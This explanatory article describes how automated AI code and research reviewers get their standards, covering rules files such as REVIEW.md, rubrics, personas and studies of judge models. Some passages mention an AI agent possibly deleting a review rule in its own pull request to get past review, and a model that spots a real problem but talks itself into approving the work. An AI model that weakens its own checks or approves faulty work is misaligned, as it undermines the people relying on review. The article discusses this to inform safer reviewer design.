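# Whose Standards Should an Automated AI Reviewer Encode?

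## What is an automated reviewer, and where do its standards come from?

An automated reviewer is a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that examines finished work and reports problems or gives a verdict. It may have tools, such as one for running the program it is checking. Many automated reviewers check software; others check research analyses, legal work or the output of other AI systems. Each applies a standard that determines what counts as a failure and how serious a failure must be before the reviewer reports it or blocks the work.

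Competent people hold different standards. A missing test can be a serious fault to a team that maintains payment software and unimportant to someone sketching a prototype. Before it reads a line, any reviewer has assumptions about what matters and an initial degree of suspicion, which together make up its evaluator prior. The prior is "pluggable" when users can replace it with their own.

### What goes in and what comes out

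An automated reviewer takes in the work, some instructions and usually some context. It produces findings, each reporting one problem, and sometimes a verdict such as a pass, a fail or a score. In software, the work is usually a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code called a repository. The team merges the change if it approves.

Anthropic's manual *Code Review* describes how one such product works. Several agents read the changed lines and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. The product then checks each suspected problem against what the code actually does and discards false positives. It removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. A finding is labeled "Important" if the team should fix the bug before merging, "Nit" if it is minor, and "Pre-existing" if the bug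 predates the change. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

This product gives no verdict and never blocks a merge. A gate is a review that work must pass before anyone merges, publishes or acts on it. A team that wants one has to build it from the counts of findings at each severity, and whoever defines the "Important" level then decides what gets through.

Anthropic's *The reviewer* describes a similar reviewer for research work. It reads an AI system's recent answers, the plan the user approved, the saved files and the record of what ran. It typically flags problems such as a result reported as computed when nothing ran, or a citation that does not support its claim. It does not rerun the analysis or judge whether the method suited the research question, so a scrupulously reported study with a poorly chosen method could pass its built-in checks without a finding.

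An ordinary software test, by contrast, runs the program on a set input and compares the output with an answer that somebody fixed in advance. A reviewer often has no such answer. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives an example from OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose an engineer renames an internal notification from "completed" to "done". The program still compiles, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the message. The code marks the notification as experimental, so a sensible reviewer from outside the team might approve the change. A team could write a test for this name once somebody had thought of the problem. Srikanth advises using tests for whatever a team can check mechanically, and written review rules for judgement that is harder to encode.

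Some work is even further from having a right answer. Anthropic points out, in a post on building applications with several cooperating agents, that no pass-or-fail test can settle whether a page layout feels polished or generic. The engineer who wrote the post replaced the question "is this beautiful?" with four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and gave the first two more weight. The result is a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights or pass marks, that a reviewer uses to grade work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines the term more strictly, saying that the criteria should be explicit, organised, independent of one another and open to reproducible checking. Harvey LAB, a test collection that *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) draws on, has more than 1,200 legal tasks, each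 with its own hand-written rubric.

Standards also come in looser forms. A house style is a set of conventions that an organisation or team has chosen where other choices would also work. A red flag is a sign that people in a field have learned to treat as a warning of a serious fault. In business software, one example is a database query that is not limited to the records of the customer who made it. A reviewer persona is a role written into the instructions, such as strict critic or safety officer, and the model has to infer what a person in that role would object to.

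### Why organisations automate review

The main reason for automating review is the volume of code changes. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day as of September. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes a company chart for its main repository that shows about 1,000 changes on a January weekday, about 17,000 in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Anthropic's figure of 30,000 therefore looks closer to the peak than to the average for September. Even so, if each change took ten minutes to read, reading 30,000 in a day would take 625 people working eight hours each.

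AI agents write much of this code, and human review had fallen behind well before September. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that the company's code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and called code review a bottleneck. Customers told Anthropic the same, and said that many of their pull requests got only a skim. At OpenAI, the weekly number of pull requests more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026, according to Srikanth. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's reviewer was already handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company in October 2025. Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team behind Anthropic's coding agent has since handed most of the reading to machines.

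Human reviewers learn their standards over years of working with colleagues, and few teams write all of those standards down. An automated reviewer has to get its standards from somewhere else.

### Five places a standard can come from

The most basic source of a reviewer's standards is the model's training. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) observes that when a judge model gets only a loose prompt, its criteria stay latent in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody wrote these criteria down, so they show only in the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's application-building experiments, before an engineer tuned its instructions, Claude would identify a real problem, persuade itself that the problem didn't matter and approve the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read the logs, looked for judgements to disagree with and rewrote the instructions until the grading seemed reasonable. Newer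 models have since replaced the ones used in those experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and may not be as lenient.

The next source of standards is the default instructions of the vendor, the company that sells the reviewer. By default, Anthropic's code reviewer looks for bugs that would break software in use, but not for formatting problems or missing tests. According to *Codex code review in GitHub*, OpenAI's reviewer flags only issues graded P0 or P1, the most urgent grades. It doesn't report a typo in the documentation unless a team specifies in writing that typos count as P1. Trębacz and colleagues call OpenAI's balance an "opinionated guess", which seems a fair description of any vendor default.

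The third source is an organisation's policy, which covers matters such as privacy, security or fairness on which the organisation wants one answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses OpenAI's proposal to have a judge model grade ChatGPT's answers for political bias against a detailed rubric. The rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently, so the judge has to settle on one reading to grade at all. Policy rules form a shared minimum when they apply to every team and local rules can add to them but not remove them. In Anthropic's research reviewer, the vendor sets such a minimum, and users can add criteria but cannot weaken the built-in checks. In its code reviewer, however, a team's instructions take precedence over the defaults.

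Those instructions are usually in a text file that the team keeps beside the code and the reviewer reads before it starts. A team might write that log entries must not contain email addresses, or that naming problems are never more than minor. Teams tend to add rules as they gain experience. A training guide from Anthropic recommends adding a correction to the project's shared file when a review flags the same mistake for the second time. These rules can have a large effect on the reviewer's findings. Srikanth reports a test on code with planted violations of local rules, in which OpenAI's reviewer produced 98% of the required findings with the rules and 58.3% in the baseline condition.

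The most local source is an agreement made for one task. In Anthropic's application-building system, the coding agent and the evaluating agent first negotiated a "sprint contract" that defined what would count as done. The contract for one stage of a game-making program had 27 criteria. The evaluator also graded each stage on broader qualities such as functionality and code quality, and a stage failed if it scored below the pass mark on any of them. A developer can make a much smaller agreement by commenting on a pull request to ask for a review of security regressions only.

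A team that supplies no policy, file or agreement still gets a reviewer with a standard, which comes from the model's training and the vendor's defaults. In Srikanth's baseline, the reviewer made more than half of the findings that the local rules called for without being given them. The overlap was luck for the team, since nobody there had chosen it.

*The Coverage Selection Gap* seems to take the opposite view, that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric. This is true of a grader that only checks answers against a fixed list. But a list of criteria rarely settles how to weigh them against each other, so the model's own habits can still affect the verdict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a travel question. Answer A names two options and mentions the cost. Answer B picks one option and stays within 12 words.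 The rubric lists all four as criteria. If A's two strengths have a weight of 0.35 each and B's have 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. In general, let x<sub>k</sub> be A's score minus B's on criterion k, and w<sub>k</sub> the weight of that criterion. The rubric supports a winner only if the sum of w<sub>k</sub>x<sub>k</sub> has the same sign under every weighting the rubric allows.

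When criteria favor different answers, an automated reviewer may name a winner without stating the trade-off behind its choice. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion." They told six freely downloadable models which answer won on each criterion, instructed them to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted, and explicitly banned majority voting. All six models handled every clear-cut case correctly. On 1,345 conflicts, however, they still named a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. In 577 instances, a model kept its choice after the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Every time, it had chosen the answer that won on more criteria, as the banned majority rule would.

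Models that reasoned at length before answering broke the rule about trade-offs in 2 of 9,720 judgements. Reasoning helps a model follow such a rule, but it cannot supply one that the rubric omits. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, judged actual texts under a rubric that did not say how to settle trade-offs. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts, it did not state the premise behind its choice.

### Which faults count, and how much evidence

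A standard sets two things that are easily confused: which faults count, and how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before reporting it, which is its threshold. A line in a team's file that makes style remarks minor at most concerns which faults count. Anthropic's manual also suggests a rule about evidence, under which a finding about how the code behaves must cite the file and line, and an inference from a function's name is not enough. A team can set both at once, for instance by having the reviewer comment on a folder of small scripts only when a problem is severe and nearly certain.

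The threshold affects the number of false alarms, which are findings that are not real problems, and misses, which are real problems the reviewer does not report. Precision is the share of findings that are real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer finds. The invented counts below show one reviewer at two thresholds, on code with 50 real problems.

| Threshold | Findings | Real problems found | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
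| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 100 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 40% | 80% |
| High | 25 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 80% | 40% |

Real reviewers also differ in how they balance coverage against precision. In tests by CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught 69.7% of the known issues, but only 31.6% of its comments were worth keeping. Anthropic's Opus 5, at a high-effort setting, gave the cleanest set of comments in the comparison but had the lowest coverage of any Opus configuration the company had tried. Instructions can also change this balance for a single model. Trębacz and colleagues did this with guidelines that ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible.

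They also give a formula for when a finding is worth reporting. Let p be the probability that the finding is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of having a person check it, and F the damage from a false alarm. The expected value of reporting it is

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

and this is above zero when p is greater than (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose that checking costs half an hour and a false alarm does two hours' worth of damage. A bug that would cost 20 hours later is then worth reporting at any probability above about 11%, while a bug that would cost two hours needs about 63%. For a typo that would cost six minutes the required probability comes out above 100%, so the reviewer should keep quiet about it even when it is certain. The right threshold therefore depends on how much the fault matters, and a team that changes its view of what is serious ought to change the evidence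 it asks for.

A reviewer's standards also depend on who receives its findings. When OpenAI uses automatic checks to train a code-writing model, Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks because the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible. For the reviewer that comments on people's work, they deliberately gave up some recall because they expected developers to bypass a noisy tool.

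Precision and recall depend on somebody's decision about which problems are real. Suppose that 10 of the 40 real problems found at the low threshold in the table were missing tests, and that no other tests were missing. If the team then decides that missing tests are not faults, precision drops from 40% to 30% and recall from 80% to 75%, although the reviewer's comments have not changed.

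## How is a house style or a list of red flags given to a reviewer?

A team can put its standard into a single sentence of the prompt, the text a model receives with each task. At the other extreme, someone can retrain the model so that the standard becomes part of its weights. The options in between are rules files, rubrics, graded examples, rules learned from people's reactions, and models that read a policy each time they judge something. The closer a method is to retraining, the longer the standard usually takes to change and the fewer people can change it.

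### A line in the prompt

Anyone who can edit the prompt can change a persona line such as "You are a strict security reviewer" in seconds, and the next review uses the new one. A developer can also add a request that applies to only one review. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the command `/code-review ultra check my auth changes` starts a thorough review in the cloud. The reviewer receives "check my auth changes" as a note and relates its findings to it.

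A strict AI security reviewer will probably flag a password in a log. It can't check that the code keeps the team's promise to a customer never to store birth dates unless somebody writes that promise down. An instruction typed for one review also doesn't carry over to the next, and a colleague who reviews the same code may type a different one.

### REVIEW.md, a rules file for reviews

Because a rules file is stored with the code, everyone on the team can read it and see who changed it. Anthropic's code reviewer reads two such files. CLAUDE.md contains general instructions that the coding agent also follows when it writes code. The reviewer reports new violations of these instructions as minor issues, or "nits", and also reports when a code change makes a statement in CLAUDE.md out of date. REVIEW.md applies only to reviews. In Anthropic's training course, the tech lead writes it, but anyone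 who can merge changes to it can alter the standard for later reviews.

REVIEW.md is free text, so a team can include any instruction it likes. Anthropic suggests seven kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Severity | Call a finding Important only if the fault breaks the product, exposes data or stops the team undoing a release |
| Number of minor remarks | Post five nits at most and give the rest as a count |
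| What to skip | Ignore files that a program generated, and anything an automatic formatting check already covers |
| Local checks | Every new entry point for outside requests needs a test |
| Evidence | Cite a file and line for any claim about what the code does |
| Repeat reviews | After the first review, post only Important findings |
| Summary | Begin with a count of factual and style problems |

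Most of these rules make the reviewer comment less. The rule about repeat reviews, for example, keeps a one-line fix from going through repeated rounds of style comments. In *Calming Down Claude's Code Reviews*, the developer mergesort (2026) turned to REVIEW.md because Claude's reviews of a team's code were long and wordy. The post parodies them with a review that warns about potential bugs and security after a change to one piece of text.

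The severity rule probably matters most, because it affects any gate the team builds. Anthropic's default definition of Important assumes that customers depend on the code, so a team working on a prototype may want a much narrower one.

Anthropic has changed how it describes the priority of REVIEW.md. In August 2026, its manual described the file as the highest-priority instructions for every agent in the review, overriding the defaults. According to the October version, the agents that find and verify problems receive the file alongside the default guidance, and the agents that rank and report findings consult it before choosing a severity. The manual no longer states that a team's rule overrides a conflicting default, so a team that depends on such a rule should test it first.

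Anthropic warns that a long REVIEW.md dilutes the most important rules, and recommends leaving out anything that doesn't change how the reviewer behaves.

### Which copy of the file the reviewer reads

A repository can hold several versions of the code, called branches. A developer usually works on a separate branch and then asks to merge it into the default branch, which holds the version the team has agreed on. Each branch has its own copy of REVIEW.md, and the reviewer has to use one of them.

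Anthropic's hosted service reads the copy of the file on the default branch, or on the branch the change will merge into. It reads the file "never from the pull request's own changes", according to Anthropic's documentation as quoted in *Claude Code 2.1.333* (2026), a post on Start Debugging, a site that an AI agent writes. If the service read the author's copy, a developer who wanted to log customers' email addresses could delete the rule against it in the same pull request, and an AI agent told to get its change through review might do the same.

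The disadvantage is that a team can't try out a new rule before merging it. GitHub made the opposite choice for its AI assistant, Copilot. In July, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026) that Copilot would read custom instructions from the author's branch, so that teams could test them there.

Copilot now also reads REVIEW.md and CLAUDE.md. Suppose it treats them like its other instruction files, and a team uses both Copilot and Anthropic's service. If a pull request relaxes a rule in either file, Copilot would review it under the relaxed rule, while Anthropic's service would apply the old one.

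A team can reduce the risk by controlling who approves changes to the rules. GitLab's *Customize review instructions for the Agent Platform* suggests an optional setting that assigns the rules file to named owners. An author who weakens a rule might then get a lenient automated review, but a person would still have to accept the weaker rule before merging. I think Anthropic's choice is the safer default where agents write much of the code, and GitHub's is more convenient for a team that is still working out its rules.

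### When two reviews follow different rules

Until 30 November 2026, Anthropic's two code review tools followed different files. The hosted service, which comments on pull requests, followed REVIEW.md. The local `/code-review` command, which developers can run before opening a pull request, followed CLAUDE.md and ignored REVIEW.md. A developer could therefore spend time on style remarks that the team had ruled out in REVIEW.md, or get a clean local review and then an Important finding from the hosted service on the same code.

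One project worked around this with a set of instructions called *Review job*, which told the local reviewer to read REVIEW.md first and follow it wherever it conflicted with the reviewer's defaults. They conflicted substantially over real problems on lines that the author had not changed, which the local reviewer treated as false alarms by default. Suppose an author edits a function so that it sometimes returns nothing, and code elsewhere crashes because it expects a value. The local reviewer could dismiss the crash because it happens on an unchanged line. Under the project's REVIEW.md, severity depended on what the change had caused, so the crash could count as Important.

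Version 2.1.333 of Claude Code closed most of the gap. Local reviews now follow the default branch's version of the REVIEW.md in the repository's top folder, according to Anthropic's release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Since the next day's release, they also follow copies of the file in folders above the changed code, according to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.334* (2026), a Japanese news report.

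Two reviews that share a file can still differ, because each has its own defaults and the vendor can change them. oaoage reports that an update on 19 November limited the local command to bugs and breaches of CLAUDE.md. Before that, it could also suggest ways to simplify the code or make it more efficient. In August, a local review at "medium" effort reported only its highest-confidence findings, but by October the same setting gave broader coverage, so a team's threshold could have changed without any edit to its files.

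### Matching rules to the code

A model given a long list of rules also has to work out which ones apply to the change it is reviewing. OpenCodeReview, a free tool from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, uses ordinary software for that job. According to InfoQ's *Alibaba Open Sources OpenCodeReview for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), fixed code selects the files, bundles them and matches rules to them, and a model then analyses the result. The tool also has built-in checks for common faults, including vulnerabilities to two well-known attacks on websites, so Alibaba supplies part of the standard.

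Fixed matching gives the same file the same rules every time, but it depends on someone having written the right patterns. If a developer moves payment code into a folder that no pattern covers, the model stops receiving the payment rules, possibly without anyone noticing. A model that reads all the rules might still recognise the code as payment code.

Other products have simpler ways to apply rules to particular parts of a codebase. GitLab lets a team attach instructions to file patterns so that, for example, a checklist for database changes applies only in the folders that contain those changes. OpenAI's reviewer takes its rules from files called AGENTS.md. Srikanth advises teams to put general rules in the top folder and rules for one service in that service's folder, so that unrelated instructions don't take up the model's attention.

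Organisations can also set instructions centrally. GitHub lets an organisation's owners write Copilot instructions that apply across its repositories, and each repository can add its own. A GitLab administrator can choose one project's instructions as the template for every group on an installation. This is a quick way to introduce a house style, but a badly worded sentence then produces unwanted comments wherever the instructions apply.

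In the OpenAI test described earlier, the reviewer with rules made 98% of the required findings. That figure measures only how well it finds violations in a busy change. Srikanth and colleagues also wanted to know whether the reviewer keeps quiet about acceptable code, still catches ordinary bugs, and points to the right rule and line. The test suite included "safe counterexamples", changes that the reviewer was supposed to leave alone. On false alarms, Srikanth reports that broad instructions "could easily create noise". OpenAI ran the test on its own product, so a hastily written file at another company may do worse.

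### What an AI reviewer can check in a thesis

The Technical University of Munich (TUM) uses house styles outside software, in an automated reviewer for student theses and thesis proposals. TUM's *AI Review Guidelines* explain that the head of a research group pastes in the group's writing rules as ordinary text. A model turns the text into short, checkable rules and sorts them into nine categories, such as structure, citations and figures. If the text is too vague, the model rejects it and gives the reason. The reviewer stays off for the whole group until the group has usable rules.

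Only a group administrator or a platform administrator can change the rules. Corrections to single rules take effect without reprocessing. But if the administrator later reprocesses the full text, the new result replaces all of those corrections.

TUM warns that a rule the reviewer can't verify leads it to report nothing or invent findings. "The bibliography must contain at least 6 peer-reviewed publications" works because the reviewer can count them. "Write well and cite good sources" gives it nothing to measure. Requiring a novel contribution doesn't work either, because the reviewer sees only the student's PDF and can't tell from that whether someone else had the idea first.

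The sample rules mix house style with red flags. A ban on one type of diagram and a requirement for screenshots in light mode are house style. Claiming that one method beats another without giving a baseline, or reporting a number without any measure of uncertainty, is a red flag because it would worry a researcher in any group.

Even a carefully prepared rule can be ambiguous. One of TUM's sample rules asks for "at least 6–8" publications in a proposal. One reader would pass a proposal with six, and another would want eight. The reviewer enforces numbers literally, so the group needs to choose a single minimum. TUM advises groups to leave out any number that they copied from someone else's handbook and don't enforce themselves.

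The nine categories run as separate checks, and each receives only an overview and its own rules. This keeps each check's list short but makes problems that span two categories harder to catch. If a group has no rules in a category, the platform's built-in checks apply, so TUM's statement that the reviewer has no opinion of its own isn't quite right.

### Rewriting a vague rule

Suppose a team running an online shop has the rule "handle errors properly". The table shows how two invented readers, A and B, apply this rule to three changes, and what would happen under two possible replacement rules.

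| Change | "Handle errors properly" | "Log every error the code catches" | Payment rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A card payment times out. The code logs this and marks the order as paid. | A and B report it | No finding | Important finding |
| A card payment times out. The code logs this and marks the payment as pending. | Only B reports it | No finding | No finding |
| A small product image is missing. The code rebuilds it and logs nothing. | Only A reports it | Finding | No finding |

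Two readers could reasonably disagree about what handling errors "properly" means. One may dislike errors that leave no trace, while the other may think a customer should always see a message when a payment fails. The reviewer's findings would also be vague, perhaps "error handling here could be more robust", and the author would have to guess what to change.

The second rule is clear enough for both readers to apply in the same way, but they would both wrongly report the harmless missing image and overlook an order marked as paid when the shop may never have received the money. Readers must agree on how to apply a good rule, and the team must also check that the rule describes the fault it cares about.

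The third rule could be: "In the payments folder, never mark an order as paid when a charge fails or times out. Return an error or record the payment as pending. Report breaches as Important and cite the line that sets the order's status." A reviewer applying this rule might write, "Line 48 marks the order as paid after a timeout, although the charge may have failed. Record the payment as pending," so the author knows what is wrong and how to fix it.

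This version follows Srikanth's advice to limit a rule to the code it governs and to name a safe alternative. The three changes also match the trial Srikanth recommends for a new rule, which uses one change that should trigger it, one that looks similar but is acceptable, and one that is unrelated. Because the rule is specific, it doesn't cover refunds. The reviewer might still catch a bad refund as an ordinary bug, but if refunds matter to the team, somebody should add them to the rule.

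### Rubrics and graded examples

Unlike a list of rules, a rubric with weights and pass marks also determines how faults combine into a verdict. Its maintainer can change a weight in a minute, and the new weight applies to the next piece of work. Earlier scores then can't be compared with later ones unless somebody regrades the old work.

Weights can also hide a serious fault. Suppose security counts for 20% of the score and other qualities for 80%. A program that gets 2 out of 10 for security and 9 for everything else scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6, so it passes if the overall pass mark is 7. If the team also requires at least 5 on every criterion, the program fails. Separate pass marks therefore suit red flags, because strength elsewhere shouldn't make up for such faults. For house style, a weighted average is usually good enough.

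Some standards are easier to show than to describe, and graded examples are a way to show them. A person scores several pieces of work, and the model receives the work along with the scores. Anthropic did this for the design reviewer in its application-building system. Anyone whose judgement the team trusts can supply the examples, though choosing and scoring them might take a day or more. The main danger is that the model picks up the wrong pattern. If every highly rated web page has a dark background, for example, the reviewer may reward dark backgrounds.

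A pair of contrasting examples can make the model less likely to pick up on irrelevant features. TUM bans objectives that combine two verbs, and gives "Design a scheduling component" as acceptable and "Design and implement a scheduling component" as unacceptable. The two are otherwise the same, so the model has little else to infer a rule from.

### Rules learned from people's reactions

People also reveal their standards when they accept or ignore a reviewer's comments. Anthropic's hosted reviewer puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every comment. After the team merges the change, Anthropic collects the counts and uses them to tune the reviewer. Anthropic, not the team, decides how and when to do this. A click doesn't affect the current review, so a team that wants the reviewer to stop commenting on names this week should write a rule.

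A tool could apply the same idea to a single team, for instance by dropping a type of comment that the team's developers keep dismissing. The standard would then follow the team's habits without anyone writing it down. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a general feature of this sort in Claude Code, called auto memory, which lets the agent build up its own notes on a project.

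Reactions are a poor guide to which findings are correct, however. Anthropic asks for a thumbs-down when a finding is "wrong or noisy", so a real fault that annoyed the author can count the same as an invented one. An author in a hurry to merge may also vote down a correct finding. Nobody can vote on a problem the reviewer missed, because there is no comment to click on. A reviewer tuned only on reactions would probably become more agreeable, and could miss more faults without its scores falling.

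### Models that read a policy at the time of use

Companies that moderate online content have traditionally trained a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, on many examples that people have labeled. The labelers apply the company's policy, but the model is not given the policy's text. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model in two sizes that anyone can download. It receives a written policy with each item, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict with its reasoning.

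A gaming forum could use the model with a policy on posts about cheating, and a shopping site could use it with a policy on fake reviews. Whoever runs the model can rewrite the policy, and the new version applies to the next item. The policy is like a rules file in that respect, but OpenAI trained this model specifically to apply policies that other people write. Its weights therefore contain the skill of following a policy, but not the policy itself.

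OpenAI acknowledged that reasoning about every item takes time and computing power, which adds up on a site with millions of posts, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can be more accurate. A vague policy is also a problem here, as it is with the rubric for political bias.

### Further training

The most thorough method is to train the model further on examples of the judgements the organisation wants. The vendor can do this, and so can an organisation that has a model with downloadable weights and people who know how to train it, but most teams that use an automated reviewer can't. Collecting and labelling the examples may take weeks, and the organisation then has to test whether the model has become worse at anything else.

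A trained reviewer can learn distinctions that experts recognise but struggle to put into words, and it doesn't need to read a long list of rules for every review. It will also learn the experts' mistakes, and nobody can trace those to a written rule in the model's weights. If a team decides that missing tests no longer matter, it can delete one line from REVIEW.md, but with a trained reviewer it has to relabel the old examples and retrain the model, or add an instruction that may not outweigh the training.

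## How far does a reviewer's persona change what counts as a failure?

A persona is the quickest way to give a reviewer a standard, but its effects are among the hardest to predict. In some experiments, instructions like "You are a strict reviewer" changed almost nothing, while in others they outweighed everything else in the reviewer's prompt.

### One model, several reviewers

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) tested reviewer personas on 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Every persona used the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and received the conference's official reviewer guidelines. The theorist concentrated on the soundness of a paper's core ideas, the empiricist on its data and comparisons, and the pedagogical reviewer on the clarity of its explanations. The critical persona looked for flaws, the permissive one assumed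 good faith and emphasised strengths, and the default reviewer had no slant.

A meta-reviewer then read all the reviews and a reply that another AI agent wrote for the authors. It checked the reviewers' claims against the paper, discarded unsupported ones and gave an overall verdict. The table compares each reviewer's accept-or-reject verdicts with the conference's, and adds two hypothetical reviewers that give verdicts without reading the papers.

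| Reviewer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Accepts every paper | 45.5% |
| Permissive | 46.8% |
| Critical | 53.6% |
| Rejects every paper | 54.5% |
| Empiricist | 67.6% |
| Pedagogical | 70.3% |
| Default | 70.6% |
| Theorist | 71.9% |
| Majority vote of all personas | 75.1% |
| Meta-reviewer | 81.8% |
| Average human reviewer | 83.9% |

The sample had 893 accepted papers and 1,070 that Sahu and colleagues counted as rejected, so a reviewer that rejected everything would match 54.5% of the 1,963 decisions. The critical and permissive personas score within about a point of a reviewer that always gives the same verdict.

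Another of the study's measures supports the same conclusion. It averages the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. A reviewer that gives every paper the same verdict scores exactly 50%, because it is right about all of one group and none of the other. The critical persona scored 50.1% and the permissive one 50.3%, so their verdicts carried almost no information about the papers.

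The critical persona rejected nearly everything, even though its prompt included the conference guidelines. This may be because every research paper has weaknesses, so a reviewer that looks for flaws will find some. Such a reviewer needs a rule for how many flaws, or how serious, make a paper unacceptable. The critical persona's written comments don't seem to have made up for its verdicts, since a language model that compared the text of the reviews rated them far below the empiricist's.

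The meta-reviewer's result shows that opposite biases need not ruin a panel. In a simple vote, a reviewer that nearly always accepts and one that nearly always rejects cancel each other out, so the other personas decide. The meta-reviewer could also weigh the reasons behind the verdicts. But combining reviews doesn't guarantee a good result. A meta-reviewer that read only the reviews from the three best personas and a base reviewer scored 61.2%, lower than any of those three personas alone.

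### What "accuracy" means here

The accuracy figures measure agreement with one conference's decisions in one year. The 1,070 "rejected" papers include 500 that their authors withdrew. Sahu and colleagues also describe a paper that the conference rejected even though all its human reviewers scored it favourably, so a persona that agreed with those reviewers would be counted as wrong.

Human reviewers and the automated personas agreed little about the papers, scoring only about 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Conference reviewing is therefore a good example of work with a disputed standard.

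The figures also depend on the mix of papers. ICLR accepted about 32% of its full pool of 11,672 submissions, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have matched about 68% of the decisions. A critical persona could score fairly well on that pool without being any better at distinguishing accepted papers from rejected ones.

### A different threshold or different faults

Some personas change only the threshold for reporting a fault. A strict reviewer then reports everything a lenient one does, plus findings that rest on weaker evidence. Other personas change which faults the reviewer looks for. A theorist and a pedagogical reviewer will each report problems that the other would leave out at any threshold.

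Sahu and colleagues reproduce several reviews of the rejected paper, which is about hiding watermarks in images. The theorist and the pedagogical reviewer both recommended rejection, but an author who fixed all of one reviewer's objections would still face most of the other's. The theorist mainly objected that the paper proved no new theorem and didn't justify the form of a key formula. The pedagogical reviewer complained that the central ideas came only after dense algebra, that figures were missing and that a newcomer would struggle.

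Another automated review of the same paper recommended acceptance, even though it objected, like the theorist, that the results came from single runs and had no confidence intervals. The two reviews reached opposite verdicts because a reviewer's standards include how serious a fault must be to justify rejection, as well as what counts as a fault.

The personas that looked for different faults stayed within about three points of the default reviewer's accuracy. The permissive and critical personas, which mainly changed the threshold, fell 24 and 17 points below it. A team that looked only at verdicts might conclude that the theorist and the pedagogical reviewer were interchangeable, although their comments would lead an author to do quite different work. A team that wants wider coverage can run several such personas or have several roles contribute to one rubric. Adding a stricter copy of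 the same reviewer mostly adds weaker findings of the same kinds.

Personas also differ in effort. *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (2026) includes a "skimmer", which engages only superficially with a paper, and a "bluffer", which sounds authoritative after partial reading. Such a reviewer can miss a fault that it would have considered serious if it had read the relevant page.

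### When the judge already has the answer

In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave judges a task with much less room for dispute. Each judge saw a question in mathematics, science or general reasoning, along with the correct answer and another model's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched. The basic prompt told the judge to ignore the reasoning and check only the final answer. Laddha and colleagues tried six personas on five small models, with 64,824 verdicts for each combination. The judges answered either in a few words or after reasoning at length.

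The "strict" persona was a highly critical academic reviewer that penalised vagueness, missing steps and incorrect terminology, and lowered the score if it was uncertain. This wording lowers the threshold for failure and adds to the faults that count. The "lenient" persona was a supportive teacher who gave partial credit. Neither suits a task in which only the final answer matters, so a judge that acts on its persona will make mistakes.

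| Judge | Way of answering | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | Quick | 89.51% | 89.38% | 89.40% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Quick | 86.79% | 86.67% | 76.59% |
| Phi-4-mini | Quick | 88.22% | 86.86% | 86.93% |
| Phi-4-mini | Long reasoning | 87.61% | 75.70% | 86.51% |
| Qwen3-4B | Quick | 87.56% | 89.02% | 89.71% |
| Qwen3-4B | Long reasoning | 87.81% | 87.71% | 87.79% |

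Alibaba's Qwen3-14B hardly changed across the six personas, with its best and worst results only 0.08 points apart. The lenient persona lowered the score of Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B by 10.2 points, or about 6,600 more wrong verdicts. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the model began judging whether an attempt was reasonable and so accepted wrong answers. They think the opposite happened with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. When it had the strict persona and time to reason, its reasoning led it to reject correct answers.

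When the models reasoned at length, personas made less difference to LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B but more to Phi-4-mini. Only the Phi-4-mini result fits the suggestion that long reasoning gives a persona more opportunity to steer a model. In quick mode, all six personas made Qwen3-4B more accurate, including the strict and lenient ones. A persona's label is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on a particular model.

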